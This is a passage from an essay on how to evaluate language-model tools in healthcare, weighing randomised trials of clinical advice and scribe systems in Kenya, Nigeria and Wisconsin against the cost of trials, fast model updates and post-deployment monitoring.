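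In Nigeria, following the advice more often might not have helped. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and those about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations and chose the helpful ones only slightly more often than chance, so keeping a person in charge provided little protection against poor advice. The two studies used different standards, however. The Kenyan reviewers had only the records, as did the academic physicians in Nigeria, who reached a more favourable view.

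The most direct test for a general effect on attention is to randomise the alerts. The software scores every patient but shows the alert for only half of those it flags. If both halves improve equally compared with earlier patients, the content of the alerts isn't the cause. This works best for alerts that teach staff little, because staff apply what they learn from one patient to the next.

### Whether every system needs a trial

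Trials are slow and expensive, and may be impractical for rare outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations in which detecting a modest effect on events such as hospitalisation or death would require more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. Patients in the control arm also go without a tool that may help them.

Language models also change faster than trials finish. The Kenyan trial used one fixed version of GPT-4o and enrolled its last patient in July 2025. By the time the results appeared in the summer of 2026, much stronger models were available. If researchers allow updates during a trial, the result is an average over several versions, and the harm from one update can mask the benefit of another. Afshar and Baumann could not prevent updates, because the vendor could change the scribe without telling them. Validation is burdensome even without a trial.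 Mahbub and colleagues point out that experts would have to repeat the labelling for each new task, model update or health system, and that many projects stall at the pilot stage as a result.

These are good arguments against demanding a trial of every version of every system. Some text systems don't need a trial at all. Software that measures the outcome of a study, as in the goals-of-care trial, only needs to measure it accurately. The same is true of software that a hospital uses to count its asthma patients.

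The argument from obsolescence is weaker for systems that advise staff, because a trial of such a system largely tests how people respond to alerts, and a better model may not change that. If doctors dismissed 88% of the opioid screener's alerts without checking them, they would probably dismiss most alerts from a more accurate screener too, at least until they learned to trust it. A trial of an old model can therefore still be informative about a new one, although the Nigerian results would need repeating because the advice in that case was often unhelpful.

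Trials can also be cheaper than the Kenyan one. The Wisconsin scribe trial took its burnout questionnaire from a survey the health system already used, and drew other outcomes from its computer logs. If a hospital has to introduce software in stages anyway, randomizing the order adds almost no cost.

Monitoring after deployment catches failures that a single trial would miss. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) describes one that occurred before the Wisconsin trial began, when the accuracy of diagnosis codes fell from 79% to 35% after a change to a note template. The team noticed, redesigned the template and retrained staff, and accuracy recovered. The fault lay in the hospital's own template, so testing by the vendor would not have revealed it. But monitoring can show only that something has changed. If burnout rises across a hospital where everyone has a scribe, monitoring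 cannot show whether it would have risen more without scribes.

Repeated smaller trials would fill part of that gap. When a new version arrives, a hospital could give it to a random half of its clinicians for some weeks while the rest keep the old one. Such a trial could detect changes in how often clinicians follow advice, or in how many errors an audit finds, but it would be far too small to detect changes in deaths or hospitalisations. Researchers could pool the results over several versions, and four or five trials the size of the Kenyan one would reach 40,000 patients. Pooling would be informative only if the versions had similar effects. Hospitals would also need contracts that let them hold back an update for some users, a right the Wisconsin team did not have.
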